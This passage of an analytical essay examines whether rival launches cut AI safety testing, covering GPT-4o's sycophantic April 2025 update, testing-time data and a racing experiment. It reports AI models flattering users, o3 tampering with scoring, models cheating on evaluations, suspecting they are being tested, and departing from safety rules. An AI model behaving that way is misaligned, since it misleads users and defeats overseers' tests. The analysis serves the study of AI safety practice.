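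OpenAI answered the Raines in court on November 25, 2025. It said that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before release, according to the NBC News report *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. The company also argued that Adam Raine had broken its terms of use and got around its safeguards. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) also quotes the passage about his earlier suicidal thoughts. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI added that the family had quoted his chats selectively. These arguments concern the cause of his death and don't explain why OpenAI chose May 13 as the release date. It is also hard to assess whether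 the testing was thorough without knowing which tests the company ran and when.

Plaintiffs can normally demand internal documents in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over evidence, and these could include the missing schedule. Progress has been slow. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge combined 12 of the cases for joint handling and paused them until a trial judge could take over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported that there were about two dozen cases by late July and that lawyers expected 50 or more. No internal document about the original launch date seems to have become public through these cases.

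### Tests for catastrophes and harm from conversations

Even if the lawyers are right about the date, more time might not have protected Adam Raine, because the rushed tests looked for other dangers. OpenAI's system card lists four categories of catastrophic risk: hacking, weapons such as biological ones, persuasion, and the model's ability to act on its own. OpenAI tested persuasion by comparing the model's effect on people's political opinions with that of articles by professional writers, and GPT-4o did better in three of twelve comparisons. Another month of such work would have taught OpenAI more about these risks, but not about what happens to an unhappy teenager who talks to the model every day for half a year.

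Testing longer conversations might have shown some of this. The Raines' lawyers point to figures that OpenAI published in August 2025 with its next main model, GPT-5. GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100% of the time when tested with single requests, but only 73.5% of the time in conversations with several turns. The lawyers infer that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single requests. That goes too far, since outside testers in 2024 held longer conversations and covered self-harm. But the gap between the two scores is large, and a team could have measured it in 2024 without needing months. OpenAI's main problem here was probably its choice of tests, not how long it spent on them.

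Harm that builds up slowly is even harder to catch before a launch. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied ChatGPT's emotional effects in the autumn of 2024, according to a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They surveyed more than 4,000 users and had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, while the humanlike voice made no difference. This does not prove that heavy use caused those outcomes, since unhappy people may talk to chatbots more. A month-long study would have taken longer than any launch delay that OpenAI's staff are known to have requested.

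The rush may have mattered anyway. Testers had noticed early signs of attachment. Some users wrote to the model as if to a friend, with remarks such as "This is our last day together", and OpenAI wrote that the matter needed further study. A team with more time might have started that study sooner. But the danger was not new to the company. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, had tested OpenAI's technology around 2020 and found that it sometimes gave disturbing guidance about eating disorders and suicide. She told the Times that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". OpenAI had not developed the right test in the four years since then, so it might not have done so with a few extra weeks in May.

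The other reason concerns ChatGPT's rules. On May 8, 2024, five days before the launch, OpenAI published its Model Spec, a rulebook for how its models should behave. The Raines' lawyers say it replaced a flat refusal to discuss self-harm with an instruction to let users feel heard and not end the conversation. They blame the rushed timetable for contradictions in the new rules, which required the model to refuse requests about suicide but also to assume the best about users' intentions. Elsewhere in the same filing, however, they call the change intentional and say OpenAI wanted people to use ChatGPT more. Both could be partly true, but a deliberate policy would not have needed a rush. They also say that OpenAI loosened the rules again in February 2025, nine months after Google's conference, and that Adam Raine's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day to more than 300.

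GPT-4o's May 2024 launch was clearly close to a rival's, but it is less clear whether it was a safety failure. There was no scandal about the text model in the next few weeks, and the harm that plaintiffs now attribute to it surfaced more than a year later, after several updates.

### The update of April 2025

One of those updates is the clearest safety regression among the famous cases. OpenAI began sending a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. Users soon complained that it flattered them absurdly. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Researchers call this sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines as a pattern in which a model "single-mindedly pursue[s] human approval". OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025)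 that the model had also been validating doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

The company had already published a shorter explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in which it said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The longer one describes how this happened. To make an update, OpenAI first trains the model on examples of good answers. It then has the model write answers of its own, scores them and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score combines several reward signals, which measure such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. In simplified form, with two signals, it is a weighted sum:

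score = *w*₁ × (main signal) + *w*₂ × (user feedback)

For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also reward agreement. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how this can happen even if the main signal doesn't change. Say an honest answer gets 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 from users, and a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the honest answer wins, 0.74 to 0.66. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer wins, 0.72 to 0.68, and training then pushes the model towards flattery. OpenAI has not published its weights. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked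 beneficial when staff tested it alone.

Three kinds of check failed to stop the release. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small share of users who tried the new version liked it, as users would be expected to if its flaw was being too eager to please. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the favorable evaluations and user trial instead, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

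OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. But the journalists Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the candidate, which staff called HH, too eager to validate users and keep conversations going. Three employees said the team opened a chat channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Four said users in the trial had been more likely to come back to HH every day, a measure that mattered a great deal to the product team. If the employees are right, people inside OpenAI had identified the flaw before the release, as Google's testers had with Bard.

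Running out of time did not cause the testers to miss the problem in either account. More time could have helped in one way, since OpenAI was already working on sycophancy tests and could have delayed the update until they were ready. But Anthropic had built such a test in 2022, and it is hard to blame the schedule of a single update for OpenAI going years without one.

GPT-4o clearly became too sycophantic, but it is unclear when this began. The April version was probably the worst step in a longer decline. OpenAI replaced it with a version from late March, known internally as GG, but Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The company kept GG to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding. In March, Altman and other leaders had also received strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as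 nobody else had.

The order of events also matters for the lawsuits. Adam Raine died on April 11, two weeks before HH was released to the public, so that version played no part in his death. In the Lines complaint, the lawyers quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o gave "overly supportive but disingenuous" responses just before describing the rushed 2024 launch. OpenAI was writing about the April 2025 update, but readers could easily conclude that it had admitted a flaw in the original model.

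### Rival releases in spring 2025

Several competitors released models around the same time. On April 9, Fortune (2025) criticised Google for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety report it had promised. The table counts days from April 25, when OpenAI finished distributing its GPT-4o update.

| Rival release | Date in 2025 | Distance from the update |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, experimental version | March 25 | 31 days before |
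| Meta's Llama 4 | April 5 | 20 days before |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, preview | April 17 | 8 days before |
| Alibaba's Qwen3 | April 28 | 3 days after |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | May 22 | 27 days after |

With a two-week window, the update falls near two rival launches, but no evidence connects it to them or to the others. OpenAI's two explanations don't mention a competitor or a deadline, which is not surprising, since a company would rather admit a technical error than a race. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't mention one either, which is more telling. Their sources were willing to say that usage figures had outweighed the testers' objections, and would have had little reason to hide a rush to beat Google. OpenAI also expected the update to get so little attention that it did not plan to announce it, which would be an odd way to answer a rival.

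A change in OpenAI's safety rules came closer to the GPT-4o update than most of these releases did. On April 16, nine days before the fine-tuned model began flattering its users, Fortune (2025) reported that the company had revised its Preparedness Framework and removed persuasion from the dangers it covers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also criticised the revision for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, though he was happy overall to see the framework updated. The revision probably made little difference, because the old persuasion test measured shifts in political opinion, and OpenAI still carried out its trial and expert review.

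Competition may also have contributed less directly. OpenAI needed to justify its valuation, and by April 2025 the number of people who returned each day had become an important measure of success. In October, Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told staff that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and linked to a memo with the goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. His message came six months after the update, so it cannot explain that decision, but it does show how rivals can make a company value the kind of numbers that favored HH. This pressure lasts all year, however, and isn't specific to launches.

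## Whether rivals' moves reduce safety work: insider accounts and laboratory games

In April 2025, less than a year after OpenAI squeezed GPT-4o's final evaluation into one week, Cristina Criddle reported in the Financial Times that people who tested OpenAI's models were again complaining about too little time. *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (Goldbach, 2025) reproduces her article. Her sources described how OpenAI had come to work in general, so their accounts bear on two links in the causal chain: whether rivals affect release dates, and whether testing time shrinks as a result.

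### The Financial Times report

Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told Criddle that it had become less thorough, with too little time and money to find and reduce risks. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its March 2023 release, but some had less than a week with o3, a model built to reason through hard problems. People familiar with the matter blamed "competitive pressures" and named Meta, Google and xAI as rivals. One person testing o3 called OpenAI's push for a faster release "a recipe for disaster" and said the push came from increased demand.

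Two further complaints were about how OpenAI tested its models. OpenAI had promised to customise its models to see how much damage a determined user could do, for instance by training one on virology data and then asking it for help creating a more transmissible virus. Criddle reported that OpenAI had done this only in a limited way, with an older and weaker model. OpenAI also tested checkpoints, which are versions saved before a model is finished, and a former employee called it "bad practice" to release a different version from the one the company had evaluated.

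OpenAI replied that its evaluations took less time because it had made them more efficient, partly by automating them. It said the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the released models and that there was no agreed recipe for the customised versions. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness.

Some later coverage went further than Criddle. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that, according to some OpenAI researchers, the company was no longer rigorously testing for risks such as biological weapons. But in its o3 system card, OpenAI describes several sets of biology tests, including 350 virology questions, and says it also tested a version of the model trained not to refuse. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* is closer to the original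 complaint, reporting that OpenAI had published a result for GPT-4o after special training in biology but none for its newer models.

The six months of testing for GPT-4 are also an imperfect benchmark, because the public was already using a version of the model in Bing before the official testing period ended. The later part of those six months also overlapped with the competition between Bard and Bing, yet GPT-4 got OpenAI's longest known evaluation. We would not expect that if a rival's launch reliably cut testing short, though OpenAI was ahead at the time and may have felt it could wait.

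### How long outside evaluators had

Outside evaluators sometimes publish how long they had to test a model, which is better evidence than anonymous recollections. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen collected these figures from system cards and evaluators' reports, with help from an AI model and some checking by hand. Most of the figures come from METR, a nonprofit that measures what models can do on their own, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

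| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| OpenAI's o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK institute | Under a week |
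| OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK institute | 8 days |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |

METR had more time with o3 than with either of the earlier OpenAI models in the table, and more again with GPT-5. Testing time fell steeply between GPT-4 and the models of 2024, but METR's time with OpenAI's models then roughly tripled, so "months became days" is too simple a description of what happened at OpenAI. This doesn't refute Criddle's sources, who said that *some* testers had less than a week, and METR itself was not satisfied. Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying that it evaluated o3 in "a relatively short time" and expected more effort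 to bring out better performance.

The figures for Anthropic look worse, at least for the UK institute. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also received Claude Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before launch. It declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that he had criticised OpenAI for this sort of thing before, and that now "even for Anthropic" outside testers had only days. In July 2026, some testers told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that they had far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often shared one connection to the model with other groups, and its usage limits stopped them from running large tests in the time they had.

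The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Only GPT-5, which METR received four weeks before release, comes close. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious vulnerabilities. They can run existing tests, but they seldom have time to design new ones, adapt old ones to the model or repeat a test that failed. Longer evaluations have a drawback too, since the developer may keep changing the model and never release the version that was tested. The two complaints about OpenAI are therefore hard to satisfy together, because a company that wants a long evaluation of the finished model has to delay its release for a month.

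Access times often go unreported, so the table may not be representative. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that outside groups have only rarely had access more than a few weeks before a launch. The UK institute had no access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Anthropic was then limiting the model to selected American organizations because of its capabilities in cybersecurity and biology, so a study that counted zero days of British testing as a sign of haste might well be wrong.

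### A late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's safety tests and limitations. The card was still missing on April 9, when Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had apparently broken its promises. The company had agreed at the White House in 2023 to publish such reports for all major new models, and had made similar commitments to the G7 later that year and at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

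Critics blamed competition. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology said companies that could not keep even their basic transparency promises were "clearly releasing models too quickly". Google's spokesperson said the company had tested the model before release and that the report was "forthcoming", but did not answer when asked whether the British or American government institutes had examined the model.

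Outsiders could not tell from Google's late model card whether the company had skipped some tests or had done them all and been slow to write them up. Bankston's suspicion is reasonable, since a company in a hurry would probably put off the paperwork first. But he inferred the rush from the missing document, so a test of the commercial-pressure hypothesis can't use that rush to explain why the document was missing. Google's delay was also not unusual. Earlier that year, OpenAI had published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks after launch.

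### Whether pressure is the reason

The people who complained to Criddle were better placed to know how much time they had than why they had it. An outside tester receives a model and a deadline but does not sit in the meeting where executives choose the date, and Criddle does not say whether any of the eight did. Her two named critics, Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler, had both left OpenAI. Testers also have a professional reason to want more time, whatever the reason for the deadline. The source on GPT-4o described Murati refusing a specific request for delay because of a specific date, but nobody has given a similar account for o3.

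OpenAI's explanation, automation, is at least partly true. In the o3 system card, OpenAI says that it ran evaluations throughout training and on intermediate versions, then ran a final automated round of tests on the versions it meant to release. If most of the work happens earlier, a short final stage is less alarming. But automation mainly speeds up existing tests. It would have done little to help Apollo, which needed to invent new experiments for Claude Opus 4.6, or the GPT-4 tester who saw dangerous capabilities emerge only after two months.

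The newer models may also have needed less testing because they changed less, which is plausible for small updates but a rather weak argument for o3. GPT-4 was a large step up from anything OpenAI had released, while o3 followed o1, a reasoning model that METR and others had examined seven months before. But METR found that o3's abilities exceeded its projections from past trends. It also caught the model cheating in about 1% of all attempts. In one exercise, o3 had to make a piece of code run faster and tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs. Two or three weeks of work were enough to find at least one of these surprises.

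Frequent releases also limit how long companies can test each model. Mowshowitz put the gap between Anthropic's releases at a month or two by early 2026. A company on that schedule can't spend six months testing each model unless it tests several at once. Competition is probably a large part of why releases are so frequent, but this pressure is year-round, like the gradual drift towards products that Rosie Campbell described in court.

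Criddle's sources don't help separate general competitive pressure from pressure around a particular launch, because they named three rivals but no particular product. The published access times hardly help either. METR had about a week with each of the models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in February 2025, as one might expect if the two companies were hurrying each other. But when both released models again in November 2025, METR had two weeks with OpenAI's. These cases are too few to support a conclusion, but it is useful to compare how long the same developer gives the same evaluator with and without a rival's release close by.

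### A race in the laboratory

Researchers can't assign real companies to race or not, but they can pay people to play companies in a game. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and matched them in pairs. Each person played a company racing another to develop a technology. The main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions.

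In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Unsafe also paid better at once, whatever the rival did:

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. The danger came at the end. A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race, with a probability that grew with the share of Unsafe choices:

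chance of setback = maximum risk × (Unsafe rounds / all rounds)

The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Since a race lasted nine rounds on average, two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 units each (50 + 9 × 1). Two who always chose Unsafe could expect 68 units each (50 + 9 × 2), multiplied by their chance of avoiding the setback.

| Maximum risk | Participants | Share of Unsafe choices | Expected units if both always choose Unsafe |
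|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 61.2 |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 27.2 |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 6.8 |

People chose Unsafe more than half the time even when mutual recklessness would have lost them nearly everything. Fernández Domingos and Han had not predicted this result. Before collecting data, they registered the hypotheses that people facing a 90% risk would play more safely than people facing 60%, and that people's general taste for gambling would predict their choices. The results supported neither. They added the 10% group later, and all their findings about falling behind come from exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns after seeing the data and are more likely to find flukes.

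The effect of falling behind is also smaller and less certain than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest statistical model, each step behind multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.34 if both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to 57%. The result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant when the model leaves out the player's first move (p = 0.113).

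The effect also reverses among players who had just chosen Unsafe. For them, the estimates imply that being ahead went with more Unsafe play. When the rival had chosen Safe, the coefficient on a player's lead moves from −0.296 to −0.296 + 0.466 = 0.170. Simpler versions of the model, which don't separate these situations, show no clear effect of lagging. A fairer summary is that players who had been cautious became somewhat less cautious when they fell behind.

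The rival's last move was a better predictor. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just done so, enough to raise a 50% chance to 65%. But in a second model that allows for some pairs being more reckless overall, the estimate falls by about half and narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057), so part of the apparent imitation may be a difference between pairs.

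After each round of the game, the screen showed players whether their rival had played Safe or Unsafe. By contrast, when Google launches a model, OpenAI learns how good it is, and so whether its own models have fallen behind, but not how many days Google spent on testing. A real launch therefore resembles the weaker of the game's two signals, which was whether a player had fallen behind.

The experiment also differs from a real product race because only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who was losing could choose Unsafe at no risk unless it brought him level or put him ahead. Some of the extra recklessness among players who were behind may therefore reflect calculation rather than fear. A company that releases a dangerous product while in second place has no such protection, and much of the harm falls on its users. More importantly, every participant had a rival. Without a comparison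 group that developed the technology alone, the experiment can show how people behaved while competing, but not whether competition made them less safe.

Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model, a simulation in which successful strategies spread because players imitate them. It has four strategies. Two never change: Always Safe and Always Unsafe. The other two copy the rival's previous move and differ only in how they open. Conditionally Safe starts with Safe, and the awkwardly named Conditionally Antisocial Safe starts with Unsafe. A player with strategy B, earning *f*_B on average, switches to strategy A with probability

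1 / (1 + exp(−β(*f*_A − *f*_B)))

where β measures how strongly players respond to differences in earnings. Now and then a player also switches at random. When players respond strongly, Always Unsafe dominates at a maximum risk of 10%, the strategy that opens with Unsafe and then copies dominates at 60%, and the one that opens with Safe dominates at 90%. Always Safe never does well, because a rival can choose Unsafe once, gain half a step and win with hardly any risk.

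The model reproduces the general pattern in the experiment: the 10% group differs clearly from the others, while the 60% and 90% groups differ little. But it fits best when β is only 0.01 and random switching is fairly common. At that β, a strategy that earns 50 units more attracts an imitator 62% of the time, not much above the 50% expected by chance. The researchers also chose the four strategies after seeing how people had played. So the model gives a coherent explanation of how recklessness could persist in a race, but its fit to the experiment is not independent evidence.

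### From less testing to missed dangers

Suppose that rivals do cut testing time. How much more would a company miss? Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, give a way to think about this. They place dangers on a single scale of severity and let *r* stand for how sensitive the tests are at each point on it. If *r* is the same everywhere, and a model's true danger lies a distance *d* above some limit, then the tests fail to notice that it has crossed the limit with probability

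exp(−*r* × *d*)

If *r* = 2 and *d* = 1, which are invented numbers, the tests miss the problem about 14% of the time. If halving the testing time also halved the sensitivity, that figure would rise to about 37%. Bova and colleagues name competition between laboratories as one of two main reasons why testing might fail, because it can keep companies from building good tests or acting on the results. Such a model can include a rival's expected release as a soft deadline, which no rule imposes but a company hates to miss. Testing then stops when the rival's release is due, whether or not *r* is high enough.

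The formula also covers dangers for which a company has no test, as with GPT-4o's sycophancy. In that case *r* is zero, and the chance of a miss is 100% however long testing lasts. OpenAI had a similar problem in 2026 with an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited use by staff, OpenAI saw unwanted behaviour that its existing evaluations had not captured. It paused access, wrote new tests based on that behaviour, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access.

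Outside evaluators face the same limit. When METR (2026) examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that June, it had unusually deep access, including the model's raw reasoning and a version without the usual safeguards. It tried to estimate the length of software task, in human working time, that the model could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted the cheating as success. METR considered neither figure robust and attributed this to the cheating rather than the schedule.

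Insiders and outside evaluators have established that some tests became very short, and several insiders believe that competition is the reason. Players in the laboratory game took large risks when racing, perhaps more so when they fell behind. Neither kind of evidence shows that shorter tests lead to more failures. Fernández Domingos and Han built the effect of unsafe behavior into the game's rules, under which every Unsafe choice raised a winner's chance of a setback by a fixed amount. Criddle's sources feared a disaster from o3, but they spoke before its release and could not point to a failure that another month of testing would have prevented.

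## Launches that did not fail and failures without a rival launch

Bard, Bing Chat, Gemini's image generator and GPT-4o became the standard examples because something went wrong with each of them. Critics then looked for a rival launch nearby and found one. Hardly anyone writes about a product that came out a day after a competitor's and worked, so from these cases we can at best estimate how often a rival launch was near when a product failed, which is *a*/(*a*+*c*) in the two-by-two table. The commercial-pressure hypothesis is about how often a product fails when a rival launch is near, or *a*/(*a*+*b*). Even the first fraction is doubtful, because critics writing about racing tend to leave out failures with no rival launch nearby.

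Choosing cases by their outcome isn't always a mistake. Doctors who study a rare disease often start with people who have it, since waiting for healthy people to fall ill could take decades. They then find similar people without the disease and compare how many in each group met the suspected cause. A researcher could do the same with failed and successful launches, using the odds ratio:

odds ratio = (*a*/*c*) / (*b*/*d*) = *ad*/*bc*

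A ratio of 1 means that failures are no more common near a rival's launch than at other times. In the invented market described earlier, 80 of 100 launches are near a rival's and 20% fail in both groups, so the ratio is (16 × 16)/(64 × 4) = 1. If only one of the 20 other launches had failed, the ratio would be (16 × 19)/(64 × 1) = 4.75. The ratio can't be calculated from the famous cases alone, because they provide only *a*, the number of failures near a rival's launch.

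Hand-picked examples from the other cells can't be used to estimate a ratio either. They can refute the cruder versions of the hypothesis, in which hurried launches always go wrong or products fail only when a rival launch is close.

### Close launches with no known serious failure

On September 22, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and within hours OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models in the same family as its best one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI release cheaper AI even as safety fears grow* reports that both companies were under a lot of pressure from investors who wanted returns and Chinese companies selling cheap models, and that Anthropic expected to go public within weeks. If competition on a particular day causes failures, a failure was more likely than usual that day.

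No serious failure of these models seems to have become public in the following ten weeks. Three earlier pairs also had no known disaster, although they did draw complaints.

| Launches in 2026 | Gap | Problems reported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, February 5 | Minutes | A watchdog alleged that OpenAI broke a safety law, which OpenAI disputes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, April | One week | Slightly worse results for GPT-5.5 on some safety tests |
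| Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, early September | About two days | GPT-6 Astra strayed from safety rules more than its predecessors in British tests |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol and Luna, September 22 | Hours | Some worse test results for Opus 5.5, which Anthropic published at launch |

The outside testing of Opus 5.5 was not unusually short. METR (2026) had access for ten business days, which is half of what the European code suggests but more than the three working days the UK institute had with Opus 4.6. However, METR mainly examined whether the model could speed up AI research, and did not try to judge its alignment, meaning how far it does what its developers intend. Anthropic assessed alignment itself. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), it reports its best result so far on an audit of thousands of simulated scenarios, but acknowledges that the model often suspects it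 is being tested, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

The detailed results are more mixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model did better than Opus 5 in long conversations about biological weapons but worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards that customers get, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Like those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, these worse scores are not linked to any known harm. Counting them as failures would move Opus 5.5 from cell *b* to cell *a*.

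For its half of the pair, OpenAI added an appendix on Sol and Luna to GPT-6 Astra's safety report on launch day, whereas Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was weeks late. Fifteen days after the launch, OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a report on an update to both models, with tests of whether they obey restrictions and avoid deceiving users. Companies update their models all the time, so an update that soon does not necessarily mean the originals needed repair.

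Ten weeks is also a short time in which to judge a launch. GPT-4o's launch in May 2024 would have counted as a success for more than a year, until the lawsuits began. Every entry in cell *b* is therefore provisional, and the newest are the least certain.

The pair of launches from early September looks worse now than it did at first. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported the release of Astra on September 3, two days after the date on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. On September 28 the UK institute published a study in which Astra departed from safety rules more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 had, according to Thanh Niên's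 *OpenAI hủy công bố mô hình AI vì lo ngại an toàn*, which relays a report by the news agency AFP. That is a regression in the looser sense that developers use. But it could also happen simply because a more capable agent finds more ways to overstep, so the two-day gap doesn't explain much.

February's pair is the closest of the four. Both companies had planned to launch at 10:00 Pacific time, and Anthropic launched 15 minutes early, according to El Español's *La guerra entre ChatGPT y Claude se agrava* (2026). Here Anthropic does seem to have moved its launch because of a rival, presumably to be first, but 15 minutes is too short for any useful testing.

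Opus 4.6 is the best example of a launch that did not fail despite thin safety work and competition. A rival launched the same morning, and no serious public failure followed. Outside testers had only days with the model, and Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's normal tests could no longer rule out that the model had reached the company's next danger threshold for autonomous research. Anthropic went ahead partly on the basis of a survey of its own employees. If Opus 4.6 had caused a scandal, critics would surely cite all of these details. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision to release the model but thought the system behind that decision had broken down. He had seen the same breakdown with Opus 4.5 in November, so it is hard to blame on OpenAI's plans for February 5.

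GPT-5.3-Codex, the OpenAI model in that pair, drew a legal complaint within days. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that it was the first model OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's safety framework requires special safeguards against deception and sabotage at that level, and a California law, SB 53, requires companies to follow their own frameworks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had launched the model without those safeguards. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards are needed only if a model can also work alone over long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex could not, but admitted it had no definitive way to measure this.

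This dispute is about procedure, and the model isn't known to have done anything terrible. In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, Mowshowitz noted slightly worse results on ordinary safety tests, but "within a range that seems fine". The allegation matters because skipping a required safeguard on the day of a rival's launch is what we would expect from the middle of the causal chain. However, OpenAI had explained its reading of the rule in the model's safety report, so the omission looks more like a deliberate interpretation than a hurried oversight.

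In April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 one week after Anthropic's model (Axios, *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model*, 2026). Mowshowitz found it slightly easier to trick into breaking its rules than GPT-5.4 and more inclined to pretend to be human, but much less likely to invent the results of tools it had used. He thought it unlikely to pose big new risks. However, he also called OpenAI's tests thin and was not confident that they would reveal a new alignment problem, so the absence of bad news is weaker evidence than it sounds.

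### Failures with no clear rival trigger

On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed the bot's prompt, the standing instructions it receives, without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning. The company promised to publish its prompts, tighten its review of changes and have staff monitor the bot around the clock. xAI can be faulted for letting an employee alter a public product this way, but there was no launch to hurry or testing period to shorten, and xAI has never suggested that a competitor was involved.

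In August and early September 2025, three bugs in the systems that run Claude made some of its answers worse. One sent requests to servers set up for much longer documents. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third sometimes made the software pass over the most likely next word. Anthropic wrote in a postmortem that its evaluations had not detected the problems users were reporting. Garbled text and broken code barely count as "badly wrong behaviour", so a strict researcher might exclude the episode. The model itself had not changed, so a longer safety evaluation before release would have made no difference.

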